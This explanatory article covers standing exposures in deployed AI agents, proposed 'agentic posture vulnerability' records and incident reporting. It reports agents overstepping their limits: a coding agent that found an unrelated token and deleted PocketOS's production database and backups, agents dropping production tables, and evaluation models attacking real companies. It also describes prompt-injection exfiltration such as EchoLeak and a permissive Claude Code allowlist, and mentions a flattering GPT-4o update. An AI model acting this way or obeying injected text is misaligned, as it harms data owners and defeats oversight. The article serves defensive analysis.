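# Standing Exposures and Incident Reports in the Oversight of AI Agents

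## Incidents, vulnerabilities and exposures in deployed agents

A standing exposure is a lasting condition in an AI agent's set-up that makes a harmful effect possible, whether or not that effect has ever occurred. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands on a computer), a browser or a database. People use agents to write software, compile research and make purchases. The same tools can allow an agent to delete records, publish private files or spend money, and an agent can have these abilities for months before anything goes wrong. Computer security already has terms for harmful events and software flaws, but a standing exposure may involve neither, so it needs its own term.

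### The parts of a deployed agent

Most current agents are built around a language model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the components around it: a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions; scaffolding, the code that passes text between the model, the user and the tools; and the tools themselves. Google's *Focus on Agents*, a map of agent components and their risks, adds the memory an agent keeps between interactions, the reference documents it retrieves, and the step that displays its output to the user.

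Much of what an agent can do depends on things outside its own software. For coding agents, *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) lists the identity and credentials the agent inherits from the developer, the networks it can reach, the settings that decide when a person must approve an action, the boundary between test systems and live ones, and the logs. An agent's configuration is the model, instructions, tools, credentials, memory, approval settings, network access and logging it is deployed with. Two people can install the same version of a product and have very different configurations. One agent might ask for approval before every command and see only test data, while the other runs commands without asking and has a key to the customer database.

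A hypothetical email assistant shows why the combination of abilities matters. It can read its owner's incoming mail, including mail from strangers, search the owner's private files to answer questions about contracts and invoices, and send messages. Each ability is useful, and none is alarming alone. Together, they could let a stranger obtain the owner's tax return by emailing an instruction to find it and send it to an outside address. The model receives both the owner's instructions and the stranger's email as text, and it may follow the stranger's. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

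The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named and warned against the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Ezell and colleagues cite a successful attack of this kind on a real product, the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, in which testers posing as attackers planted instructions in an email and extracted sensitive information without the user's knowledge. Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. In one of Google's examples, an agent emails the wrong "Mike" and accidentally shares private data.

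The assistant might still leak data if it lost the ability to send mail. Google lists other ways an agent can pass data to the outside world, including sharing a document with the attacker and opening a web page whose address contains the stolen text. An owner who checks only the "send" permission could miss them.

### Events and lasting states

Suppose the owner switches on the email assistant in March, and nothing unusual happens until May. In May, a stranger's email induces the assistant to attach a tax return to an outgoing message, but the stranger mistyped the address, so the mail server rejects the message before it leaves. A monitoring program flags the attempt. In July, another stranger tries the same thing, and this time the tax return gets out. In August, the owner changes the settings so that the assistant can't send anything without the owner's approval.

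The flag in May is a detection, a signal at one point in time that somebody still has to check. The failed message is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. July's theft is an incident, a bounded event or chain of events that caused harm or needs a formal response. The standing exposure is the state that lasted from March to August, and those five months are its exposure window. Each of the two attempts was a manifestation, a particular action in which the exposure became visible. Closure requires both the new setting and verification that the harmful effect is no longer reachable, is narrower, or is reliably gated. For this assistant, that means testing shared documents and web addresses as well as mail.

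The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has tried to standardise part of this vocabulary. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which harm results, directly or indirectly, from the way people develop or use one or more AI systems, or from a malfunction in them. They list the harms that count:

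- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is defined like an AI incident, except that the event, circumstance or series of events "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. They add that hazards include elements of a system's design, training and operating context, and may be present at any stage of the system's life.

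Under the OECD's wording, a "circumstance" is enough to count as a hazard, so the email assistant was one from the day its owner switched it on. The term therefore covers standing exposures. But it also covers the near miss in May, which was over in seconds, so a reader told only that a company recorded a hazard cannot tell whether the record refers to a past event or a continuing exposure.

In practice, the OECD collects events. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a pipeline that begins with a news service processing more than 150,000 articles a day. The service groups articles about the same event, and language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD acknowledges that publicly reported cases are probably only a subset of the total. News reports would not cover an assistant that had run in one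 office for months without incident.

Other bodies define "incident" differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the OECD's definition requires that harm has occurred. Laws that require companies to report incidents use their own, narrower definitions. The failed message in May could therefore be classified as an incident in one collection and a hazard in another, even if nobody disputes the facts.

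### What a CVE entry records

People who work in software security record flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. The common reference system is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), whose entries describe vulnerabilities, despite the word "exposures" in its name. The CVE Program's *Terminology* explains that each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, so that a supplier, a researcher and a customer know they are discussing the same thing.

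The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. It also covers "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allows someone to violate a security policy. Numbering authorities, many of which supply the affected products, assign the identifiers and publish the records. A record must identify at least one affected product and give the type or cause of the flaw, though an authority that cannot yet determine the cause may say so. It should also list the fixed versions. A fix is usually available, but the authorities should assign an identifier even without one.

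Several of the CVE Program's rules bear directly on agents. A numbering authority must not base a decision solely on a product's use of AI. It should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, though it has some discretion when a default is well documented and widely known. It should not treat an authorised user's well-documented change to a default setting as a vulnerability. It also should not assign identifiers for products that were never publicly available, such as an agent a company built for its own staff.

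CVE also has a modest purpose. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Jerry Gamblin of the firm Empirical Security described it as a solution to a naming problem, and Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that organisations cannot tell from a record which flaw to address first. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys wanted CVE information to better describe how vulnerabilities combine. His request concerned chains of flaws, and chains of working features are even further from what CVE covers.

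The CVE system handles cases like CVE-2025-55284 well. The entry, *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (CVE Program, 2025), concerns a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Code asks its user to confirm certain actions but runs commands listed as safe without asking. Before version 1.0.4, that list was too broad. An attacker who could place text in the agent's context window, the material the model reads as it works, could make the agent read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's confirmation.

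The CVE Program's record gives the flaw a severity score of 7.1, or "high". An assessment attached by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, marks exploitation as "none", so the record describes a lasting danger but no known incident. Version 1.0.4 fixed the flaw, and users on standard automatic updates received it. An administrator can tell whether a machine still has the flaw by checking the software's version number.

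The harm in that entry is a private file leaving over the network, and the email assistant could cause the same harm. But its mail reader, file search and send function all work as documented, and the owner deliberately switched each of them on. There is no faulty list to correct, and updating every component would leave the same combination in place. According to the minutes of a CVE Board discussion about a draft guide on when AI flaws should receive identifiers, most issues are in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

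Salomon and colleagues, who work for Bluebear Security, a developer of security technology for coding agents, describe an anonymised case from practice. Three developers on one team had turned off their coding agents' requests for permission before each command because the interruptions slowed them down. Their working environments also contained credentials that could reach the organisation's live (production) database infrastructure. During legitimate debugging, two of the agents issued commands to delete an entire table from a production system. In both cases, the developer had recently created the table for temporary use and intended to rebuild it. No production data was lost, and the deletions were not incidents under the organisation's criteria.

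Nothing in the set-up distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran, so a different task could have deleted a critical table. The disabled approvals would have been far less dangerous on a machine that could not reach production, and the credentials would have been less dangerous if a person had checked each command. No supplier had a defect to patch. The account rests on confidential records that outsiders cannot check, and Salomon and colleagues offer it as an illustration, without claiming to show how common such set-ups are. It shows how a set-up can stay dangerous through events that everyone involved correctly judges to be harmless.

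### Declared and effective authority

Whether a configuration contains an exposure depends on what the agent can do in practice, which an organisation's records can overstate or understate. Declared authority is what an agent may do according to the configuration files or the inventory. Effective authority is what the agent can cause, given its combination of tools, credentials, reach and enforced controls. Salomon and colleagues describe effective authority as broader than a permission in an access-management system and narrower than a tool's full set of advertised operations.

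Suppose a company's inventory lists its email assistant as "reads mail, drafts replies". The assistant's effective authority is much larger than this declared authority. Its mail credential also permits sending, because the mail service bundles the permissions. File search runs under the account of the assistant's owner, who works in personnel, so the assistant can open salary records that nobody considered when approving it. The file tool also advertises deletion, but the server rejects every deletion request from that account. A reliable block like this removes deletion from the agent's effective authority. A system prompt telling the assistant never to delete files would not, since agents sometimes fail to follow instructions.

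An agent's mandate is what the responsible people have authorised it to do for a given task, judged from instructions, policy and approved exceptions. An owner who asks for a summary of the morning's mail has not asked the assistant to send anything, even though it can. Evidence about a mandate is often incomplete, so Salomon and colleagues allow that it may support a proposed effect, contradict it or leave its status unknown. They would send unknown cases to review without presuming a violation.

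Overseers could record each standing exposure separately, with an owner and a test for closing it, or rely on incident reports, inventories and access controls. Salomon and colleagues favour a durable record, which they call an agentic posture vulnerability, that links an exposure to its manifestations and makes somebody responsible for dealing with it. A second option is to make incident reporting broader and more detailed, along the lines that Ezell and colleagues propose, so that investigators have the logs, system documentation and tool details they need to trace causes such as excessive tool access. A third is to manage exposures through existing inventories and access controls, including the least-privilege permissions that Google recommends, which limit an agent to the tools and actions it needs.

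## The case for a separate, durable record of each exposure

A conventional script does much the same thing every time it runs, so the people who maintain it can usually tell what damage it might do. A coding agent interprets a task, inspects the system, chooses tools, reacts to errors and changes course. With the same configuration, it might alter a database in one session, copy a credential in another and reconfigure a server in a third. Salomon and colleagues argue for a separate record because of this variety. If security staff respond only to individual actions, they can judge each one correctly and still leave in place the configuration that made them all possible.

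### One configuration, many different actions

Suppose a monitoring program raises an alert whenever an agent issues DROP TABLE, the database command that deletes a table. An analyst investigates, learns that the developer wanted the table deleted, and closes the alert. That is the right decision about this command, but the agent can still delete every other table its credential reaches. It might next use a different command, a script or the cloud provider's controls, none of which would trigger the alert. Salomon and colleagues describe a loop in which an action triggers a review, the reviewer closes the event, and the same configuration later produces another action to review.

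Scanning settings one at a time could catch the configuration earlier but would not show why it matters. A finding of "approvals disabled" leaves out the production credentials, the kind of work the agent does and the damage it could cause. The proposed record therefore covers the whole combination, and staff can attach any number of alerts and incidents to it.

A single fault can cause very different incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes security exercises in which Anthropic's models had to break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines online. In one exercise, a model attacked a real company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred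 rows of live data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In a third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. Cutting the internet connection would have prevented all three attacks, while a block on publishing packages would have prevented only the second.

The earliest of those attacks dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew about the open connection until July, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a September follow-up, Anthropic counted four incidents, all from the same partner's exercises. These incidents occurred in test environments, not with coding agents at work in a business, and they support only part of the argument. They show why the lasting cause needs fixing, but not that a record would have helped, since nobody can open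 a record for an exposure nobody has noticed. The measures Anthropic named in hindsight were checking every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs more closely.

Chance can also decide whether an exposure ever produces an incident. The deletions that Salomon and colleagues describe hit temporary tables, and nobody lost anything. But at PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies, a coding agent deleted the production database and its backups. The OECD monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that on 24 April 2026 the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem, searched through unrelated files and found an access token. The token was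 meant for simple jobs such as managing web domains, but it carried authority over the company's entire cloud infrastructure. It had the same authority the day before, so the exposure already existed, but there was no incident to report.

Salomon and colleagues propose an administrative record that a security team can open, assign to somebody, link to later events and close. They do not claim to have found a new kind of risk. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, already lists "excessive agency" among the main risks of applications built on language models, and traces it to excessive functions, permissions or autonomy. Security researchers have long used attack graphs to show how separate conditions combine into a route to harm.

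### The four conditions

That entry is called an agentic posture vulnerability, or APV. "Posture" is security jargon for the overall state of a system's settings and defences. A configuration contains an APV only if it meets all four conditions below. The cases are illustrations.

1. The combination that enables the effect lasts beyond a single event. Production credentials that sit on a developer's machine for months meet this condition. A token that an administrator issues for one database repair, and that expires when the repair ends, does not.
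2. The combination applies to at least one kind of task that people have approved or routinely expect. Debugging with a live database in reach meets this condition. A settings profile with every safeguard off does not, if no approved or usual work ever loads it.
3. The agent can reach a consequential effect. An email assistant that can send its owner's tax return to a stranger meets this condition. An agent that runs commands without asking, but inside a disposable environment with invented data and no network, does not, because it can destroy only that environment.
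4. The effect exceeds the agent's mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or would leave too little evidence for anyone to attribute and reconstruct it. An agent that can delete live tables with no independent check meets this condition. An agent that publishes new versions of a company's website does not, provided that publishing is its job, a named person approves each release and the logs tie the release to that person.

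The last case matters because it keeps the definition from covering every powerful agent. Organisations deploy agents to do consequential things, and a list of everything consequential would be too long to act on.

A permission that expires quickly can be renewed repeatedly, which makes its persistence hard to judge. In the coding agent Claude Code, a skill (a reusable package of instructions) can approve the use of certain tools in advance. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this approval lasts only until the user's next message. But the skill file stays on the machine and renews the approval whenever someone uses it, so a reviewer who looked at one session might wrongly conclude that the permission was fleeting.

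Under the evidence part of the fourth condition, Salomon and colleagues count poor logging as an APV only when the agent has consequential authority and the missing evidence would materially hamper attribution, a check against policy, damage assessment, containment or verification of a fix. Otherwise, they treat it as an ordinary deficiency. For example, if several agents change payment details through one shared account and the log shows only the account's name, nobody can tell whose agent made a bad change. Equally poor logging for an agent that edits draft text would not be an APV.

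A weakness of the definition is that it does not specify who decides whether a check is "required". If only written policy counts, an organisation with lax policies will have fewer APVs than a careful one with identical agents. If the security team's judgement counts, two competent teams could disagree about the same configuration. Salomon and colleagues concede that the boundary between an APV and an ordinary control deficiency is partly a matter of judgement, and that the threshold needs testing, especially when the only problem is missing evidence.

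### Judging an effect against the mandate

An agent's mandate rarely exists as one document. Salomon and colleagues would assemble it from the user's instructions, work tickets, the rules of the code repository and the organisation, the constraints of the environment and any approved exceptions. They exclude guesses about what the user secretly wanted.

Deleting a table during debugging could fall into any of the three states: supported, contradicted or unknown. A ticket that asks the developer to delete and rebuild a named scratch table in production supports the deletion. A company rule against structural changes to production outside a weekly release slot contradicts it. A request to find out why a query is slow leaves it unknown, because deleting a temporary table might be a sensible step and nobody has said whether it is allowed. If both the ticket and the rule apply, the organisation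 needs to have decided which takes precedence. Approval of the database connection doesn't settle the question, because it covers the means the agent may use but not every change it could make with them.

Agents overstep more often when a prompt leaves their permission unstated. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents take unauthorised actions during harmless tasks. In one scenario, a user casually asks an agent to tidy up a folder. The folder contains two pieces of obvious rubbish, two project files and an old-looking file that is the only copy of the production credentials. Three of the four agent products they tested destroyed the credentials.

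Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 scenarios in two versions, identical except that one prompt spelled out what the agent had permission to do. The agent overstepped in 0 to 3.9 per cent of runs with that passage and in 15.8 to 21.1 per cent without it, depending on the underlying language model. The hand-picked scenarios probably exaggerate the effect, since the gap for one model shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in a larger set that also varied other features. *SNARE* (2026), a related benchmark that searches for scenarios likely to provoke overstepping, recorded it in 19.51 per cent of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. These rates do not show how often agents overstep in everyday work, but both benchmarks support the claim that a dangerous configuration can cause trouble during ordinary, authorised use, with no attacker involved.

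### Six recurring patterns

From field observations and published guidance, Salomon and colleagues draw six patterns that an APV can follow:

- Unsafe agency configuration: the settings allow the agent more autonomy than is safe for the systems it can reach.
- Unreviewed installed capability: plug-ins, skills or tool servers let the agent do things outside the organisation's approved list.
- Over-broad connector authority: a connection to another service allows writing, administration or bulk changes that the task does not need.
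- Unmediated credential access: the agent can read or reuse credentials that are broader, or last longer, than the task requires.
- Unobserved execution reach: the agent can act through systems that leave too little evidence of what it did and on whose behalf.
- Collapsed environment boundaries: ordinary development sessions can reach live systems without any deliberate step across.

The patterns overlap, and the list is not exhaustive. PocketOS's token fits the credential pattern, but the company's test environment also had a path to its live database, which fits the boundary pattern. A tally of exposures by pattern would count that case twice. The patterns are more useful for choosing a remedy, because the place to intervene differs for each. At PocketOS, either a narrower token or a test environment without readable production credentials would have limited the damage.

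For every pattern, Salomon and colleagues give an objective under each of five headings: discover, bound, mediate, observe and verify. With over-broad credentials, for example, a team would map what each credential can do and how long it lasts, replace it with a short-lived one limited to the task, issue the new credential only when the agent needs it, match each credential issued to its use, and confirm that it really expires. The headings closely match those of Agent Baseline, a draft set of security outcomes for agents. Work under one heading does not substitute for work under another. Better logs, for instance, might make a deletion easier to investigate but leave the agent just as able to carry it out.

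### The field example as a record

In the example from practice, three developers' agents had unchecked access to production, and two of them deleted temporary tables there. The commands were authorised and did no harm, so the organisation had no reason to record them as incidents. They were probably not even near misses, because deleting those tables could not have hurt anyone.

Salomon and colleagues set out a minimum record of eight fields and fill it in for this case, leaving out dates and names. The table below follows their entries and adds what the two commands alone would show.

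| Field | What it must contain | Entry for the field example | What the two commands reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and class | A stable identifier, a short title and the type of control gap | Ungated structural changes to production by development agents; unsafe agency configuration and collapsed environment boundaries | Two separate deletions |
| Exposure window and scope | When staff first observed and last verified the exposure, and the agents, accounts, credentials and systems it affects | Three configurations, from the first verified overlap of disabled approvals and production access until either changed | Two moments and two agents |
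| Mandate basis | The task and policies used to judge the effect, including ambiguities and exceptions | Authorised debugging, with a note of whether anyone explicitly asked for structural changes to production | Nothing about permission |
| Effective authority and gap | The harmful effects within reach and the missing control | Structural changes through inherited credentials, with no independent check to tell a scratch table from a critical one | Only the deletions that took place |
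| Evidence | Configuration snapshots, policies, observations and linked events | Agent settings, session and database logs, the later review and both commands | The commands themselves |
| Owner and disposition | Who must fix the exposure, its status and priority, who has accepted any remaining risk, and the deadlines | Owners for the platform, identity and database controls; a decision to fix the exposure or accept it until a review date | No owner for the configuration |
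| Remediation | The change in authority or controls, beyond a new alert | Read-only production access by default, temporary extra access on request, and further authorisation before structural changes | No remedy |
| Closure evidence | Proof that the change worked across everything affected | A fresh test of every affected configuration, with its date and scope | No proof |

The third developer's case is the clearest example of what an event log leaves out. That developer's agent had the same settings and access but issued neither of the two commands. An investigation limited to the deletions would have missed the third machine.

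The exposure window would be hard to recover later. Two log entries record only two moments, but the danger existed from the first day that approvals were disabled and production credentials were in place at the same time. Finding that day requires old copies of the settings and access rules, so snapshots of both belong in the evidence field. If an agent deleted a critical table a year later, investigators could use the window to decide which earlier sessions to re-examine.

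Completing the record takes work because agent settings, database permissions and work tickets usually sit in separate systems with separate administrators. In the example, a single exposure needs three kinds of owner. An organisation with thousands of agents could not fill in eight fields for each by hand. Staff would need software to join the data and would have to merge duplicates, since one shared credential could otherwise generate hundreds of records.

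### From discovery to closure

Salomon and colleagues propose a lifecycle of five steps. In the field example, staff would first join the agent settings to the database permissions and confirm that the agents could make structural changes to production. They would then establish which developers and databases the exposure affected, and assign owners. Third, they would decide whether to remove the exposure, reduce it or accept it for a fixed period, with a named person responsible for the risk. The owners would then change the configuration, and finally test whether the change worked.

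With the remedy in this example, the developers could keep running their agents without approval for each command. The new checks would apply only when an agent needed more than read access to production. Salomon and colleagues warn that badly placed approvals tire people out and turn into "click-through theater", so they want strong controls at the point where an action becomes consequential.

An absence of further DROP TABLE commands would not justify closing the record, because the developers might have moved on to other work or their agents might be deleting data in some other way. A suitable test would have each of the three agents try to create and remove a dummy table in production, and confirm that the database refuses or an independent check stops the request. The tester would also have to look for other routes, such as a second credential left in a configuration file.

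Such a test can pass while the exposure remains. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that effective authority is difficult to list when agents discover new tools and credentials, call services that call other services, or delegate work to further agents. PocketOS's agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, so a test limited to the credentials it was supposed to have would have missed the danger. Closure evidence therefore depends on how thorough the search was, and it goes out of date when anyone adds a tool or a key.

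Accepting a risk also complicates closure. Salomon and colleagues allow a record to close when a named person has explicitly accepted the exposure, even though the agent can still cause the harm. Organisations need this option because some exposures are not worth removing. But the number of open records could then fall because teams are fixing exposures or merely because managers are accepting them. To tell which, an overseer needs separate counts of fixed and accepted exposures, along with the expiry date of each acceptance.

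### Four hypotheses and the evidence so far

Salomon and colleagues offer four hypotheses that others could use to test the proposal, and claim none of them as a result. The first, on severity, predicts that a model that considers the whole combination of settings will come closer to experts' ranking of configurations by risk than a model that considers a single setting. Researchers would count the pairs of configurations that each model puts in the opposite order from the experts; ten configurations give 45 pairs. The prediction is probably right, if only because security experts already think about combinations. Agreement with the experts would show that the model reproduces their opinion, but a further study would have to establish whether that opinion predicts harm.

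Another hypothesis is that an unchanged configuration will produce more kinds of consequential action across different approved tasks than across repeated runs of one kind of task. This also seems likely, since different tasks call for different actions, so the size of the difference would be more informative than its existence. If nearly all the dangerous actions fell into a few types, a modest set of alerts could cover them, and the argument from variety would be much weaker. Qu and colleagues found a stable group of common types under the more permissive products, including exposure of personal data, excessive clean-ups and unrequested configuration changes. But each type could involve many different commands, and they did not test how many of those commands a fixed set of alerts would catch.

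The third hypothesis is that, on a fixed set of tasks, reducing the agent's authority or adding an independent check will prevent more kinds of risky action than an alert rule written for one observed action. There is some indirect evidence for this. Qu and colleagues ran 500 scenarios on four agent products and found that OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2 to 4.5 per cent of runs on three shared models, while the other products overstepped in 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. With the same model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1 per cent in OpenHands to 27.7 per cent in Claude Code. The caution did not obviously reduce task completion, as OpenHands completed 74.8 per cent of the tasks and Claude Code 69.9 per cent, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

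Those differences are too large to be due to chance, and they make it hard to attribute overstepping to the language model alone. But the products differ in other ways besides when they ask for permission, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of asking. Qu and colleagues also did not compare either design with an alert rule. The hypothesis would be fairly easy to confirm, because it compares a general control with a rule for one action, whereas a real security team would have many rules. A fairer experiment would switch an independent check on and off in one product and compare the result with the full set of alerts a competent team would write.

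The final hypothesis bears most directly on whether a separate record is worthwhile. It is that an APV process, compared with handling alerts alone, should lead to more exposures with an owner, more verified closures, fewer recurrences and a shorter median exposure. Shorter exposures and fewer recurrences would be better evidence than more owners, because a process whose form has a box for the owner will assign more owners almost automatically. Researchers would need to measure these outcomes the same way in both groups and not count accepted risks as fixed. Nobody has yet published such a comparison.

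### Prevalence, interests and reception

How common APVs are is unknown. Salomon and colleagues wrote a position paper, not a prevalence study, and outsiders cannot check their one example.

Kapner and colleagues came closest to counting these exposures when they scanned the files that configure coding agents in public software repositories. They looked for broad advance approvals to run commands or use tools, and for external tool packages with no fixed version, which can change without review. Of 2,660 agent set-ups, 409 (15.4 per cent) contained at least one of these. Unfixed versions were the most common, at 9.8 per cent. Broad advance approvals appeared in the settings files of 2.5 per cent and in the skills of 3.8 per cent.

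These counts measure declared authority, but an APV depends on effective authority. A broad approval might sit on a machine with no valuable credentials, or a stricter rule elsewhere might override it. Conversely, a scan for approvals and package versions would have missed the production credentials in the field example. The sample also favours repositories whose owners publicise their agent tools, and private companies may configure theirs differently. The 15.4 per cent is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for APVs, but it shows that some of their components are easy to find.

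Salomon and colleagues note that their paper evaluates no commercial product, but their employer, Bluebear Security, sells one. Its AWS Marketplace listing, *Bluebear Security*, describes a product that provides visibility into coding-agent sessions, limits on access for each task, human approval of critical actions and audit trails, for $50,000 a year. These features match much of what the proposed lifecycle calls for, so the company stands to gain if customers or regulators begin to expect APV records. Readers can still judge the paper's reasoning on its merits, but the commercial interest matters more for the untested claim that the records will shorten exposures. A team with nothing to sell should evaluate that claim.

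Public response since August 2026 has been sparse, and no organisation appears to have reported adopting the record. One detailed reply came within days, in an article on Daniel Vaughan's website about Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. The article endorses the idea, matches each of the six patterns to existing Codex settings and concludes that these already close most of the gaps. It also calls the field example "nearly catastrophic", which is an overstatement because the developers lost nothing they wanted to keep. If the mapping is right, an organisation could remove many exposures with settings it already has, and would need the record mainly to make sure somebody applies them everywhere. The article identifies two remaining gaps. Codex does not itself issue credentials that expire with a task, and it has no built-in way to compare its current configuration with an earlier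 one, so a developer could reopen a closed exposure without anyone noticing.

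## The case for fuller and wider incident reporting

Incident reporting is an established safety practice in aviation, healthcare and industry, while the exposure record is still untested. Its basic advantage is that each report describes something that happened. A security manager who reads that an agent deleted another company's database doesn't need to be persuaded that this can happen. Many entries in a register of exposures would describe harm that never occurs, and staff who work through them would have less time for failures that have already hurt someone.

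Supporters of incident reporting can also argue that more extensive reporting would make a second register unnecessary. An organisation could describe an agent's tools, credentials and approval settings in the incident report, and report near misses as well as harm. Several proposals since 2022 partly adopt both changes.

### Causes that nobody had listed

Somebody has to recognise that a set-up is dangerous before opening an exposure record, but an incident can reveal a cause that no reviewer had considered. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o that made it excessively flattering. OpenAI later suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. A reviewer who checked the changes one by one before release would probably have missed it. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems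 for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists discovering new risks among the uses of incident reports, along with checking whether safety measures work and estimating risks for insurance.

Incidents can also show what tests leave out. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses, and compared them with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker has hidden an instruction in something the agent reads. The registry includes 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. In some, agents ran destructive commands or published material without being told to, while others involved physical machines. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would test for none of these failures.

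The comparison covers a single benchmark, and accidental deletion was foreseeable. Qu and colleagues' tests of overeager coding agents, for instance, involve no attacker either. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, which could have influenced what they collected and how they classified it. But the registry gives test designers a list of real failures to work from, and a register of exposures could not replace it because it would include only those somebody had already thought of.

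### Tracing one incident to its causes

A report that records only that "the agent leaked a file" does little to help prevent the next leak. Ezell and colleagues therefore drew on "human factors" methods from other safety-critical fields, which trace an accident to a chain of causes, from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. Their framework for agents covers three kinds of cause. The table applies it to EchoLeak, the attack in which testers used an email to extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot.

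| Kind of cause | What it covers | Possible cause of EchoLeak | Information that can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding | The scaffolding failed to filter the malicious text or stop the harmful output | System prompts, logs from the scaffolding, system documentation and change logs |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available to the agent | The attacker placed instructions in an inbox that Copilot could read | User prompts, outside material the agent read, and each tool's version, permitted actions, access requirements and errors |
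| Cognitive errors | Failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly | The model mistook the hidden commands for the user's request, or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible faults in what an agent does, without implying that it has a human-like mind. Their example is a coding agent that adds payments to a website. The agent might overlook a payment page that already exists (observation) or fail to account for the repeat billing that subscriptions need (understanding). It might build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out the code that handles errors (action). The agent's written reasoning often helps to tell these faults apart, although it does not always reflect how the model arrived at an action.

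Each possible cause is a hypothesis for investigators to test. In the EchoLeak case, the public advisories describe the attack but omit the details that would show why Copilot complied. Investigators would need the attacker's email, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, and documentation of Copilot's defences before and after Microsoft's fix. With that evidence, they could also judge whether the fix was adequate and how much risk remained. Closing an exposure record requires much the same evidence.

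Ezell and colleagues define system factors as problems in an agent's development and in the parts of the agent that stay the same across uses. One such problem can cause a class of incidents. Suppose investigators of the email assistant's July leak find that its scaffolding passes strangers' messages to the model with nothing to distinguish them from the owner's instructions. By investigating one stolen tax return, they would have found a standing exposure that already existed in March and that affects everyone else who uses the product.

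Not every lasting cause is a system factor, however. Ezell and colleagues class excessive tool access as contextual, yet the assistant's permission to send mail lasted for five months. They acknowledge that the two categories can blur, and advise analysts to put a cause in whichever one best suggests a remedy. That is sensible for explaining an event, but to find standing exposures, an investigator would have to establish when each cause in both categories arose and whether it is still present. The framework has no separate step for this.

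### Logs that outlast the exposure

Ezell and colleagues say every report should name the exact model and system version and list each tool, with the actions it allows, the services it reaches and the credentials it requires. They say companies should keep more sensitive material in case investigators ask for it, including full activity logs and a record of how the agent gained access to each tool. Access might come from the user's credentials, the developer's credentials or an account the agent created for itself.

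These records are often gone before anyone needs them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. Under a 30-day limit, an investigator who began work on the email assistant in August would find no records from March, when the exposure began.

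Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where an incident is more likely or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one. Their examples include agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases through a user's account. To follow that advice, a company has to know which of its agents can do such things before anything goes wrong, and it would need the same knowledge to keep a record of exposures.

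### A reporting scheme for compromised agents

Ezell and colleagues mostly had accidents and malfunctions in mind. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a report should contain after an attack on an agent. Two lead authors drew up the scheme with input from 23 experts in universities and industry. The scheme is preliminary. It reflects expert opinion about what investigators need and has not been tried on real cases.

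The scheme centres on the agent's trajectory, the sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls, memory use and other actions that led to the incident. One input and one output might explain a failure in a simple AI system, but an attack on an agent can begin much earlier, for example when a malicious document leaves an instruction in the agent's memory that affects a later task. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want a tamper-evident record of everything the agent read from and wrote to memory. They point out that the EU's six-month minimum for keeping certain logs could run out before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually.

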